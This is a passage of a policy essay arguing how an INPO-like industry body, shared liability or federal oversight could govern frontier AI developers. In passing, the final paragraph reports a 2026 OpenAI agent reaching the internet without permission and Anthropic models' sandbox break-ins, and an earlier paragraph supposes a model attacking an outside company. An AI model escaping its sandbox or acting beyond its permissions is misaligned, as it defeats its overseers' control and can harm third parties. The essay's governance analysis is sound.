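The leading AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas (2026) observes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. In April 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer that was not a member. INPO, the nuclear utilities' industry body, has no legal authority either, so the Forum may not need it to be effective. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) also conclude in *Voluntary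 Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, from the history of aviation and nuclear power, that voluntary bodies can make frontier AI safer.

The utilities that founded INPO mostly did not compete for customers, an advantage that an AI body would lack. A household in Pennsylvania that lost faith in its utility after Three Mile Island could not switch to another. A business that loses faith in one AI developer can switch to a competitor within a day, so an accident at one company may bring customers to the rest. Many accidents would not drive customers away at all. As AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out, a model could attack an outside company without harming its developer or users.

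AI developers share some political risk. After the incidents of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a catastrophe would probably bring strict rules for the whole industry. But the threat is vaguer than the one utilities faced in 1979, when they had just seen the accident at Three Mile Island.

A law could strengthen the common interest by copying the shared payments in the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose five developers had to split the cost of any major accident equally, and one of them had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. Each of the other four would face an expected loss of $20 million (1% of $2 billion), which would give it a reason to inspect the risky company or help it fix the problem. The payment would have to be large to matter to companies that might gain far more by winning the race. Careful developers would also object to paying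 for careless ones.

Thomas prefers compulsory membership. In his proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would write binding rules and a new federal agency would supervise it. Minor rule changes could take effect immediately, and the agency would have time to reverse them. He takes this model from finance, but NERC has a similar position in the electricity industry, where it replaced a voluntary system that had failed. Even admirers of INPO have doubted that such a body could work alone. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling, and the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

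Sharing warnings would be the easiest part of INPO's work to copy. OpenAI knew in late May 2026 that one of its agents had reached the internet without permission. If it had told other developers then, they would have had a reason to check their own sandboxes, and Anthropic might have found its models' break-ins weeks before its search in July. Inspections would be harder, since no developer wants a competitor's engineers to study its training methods. A similar body for AI could instead hire its own inspectors and bar them from working for a member company for some time after they leave.
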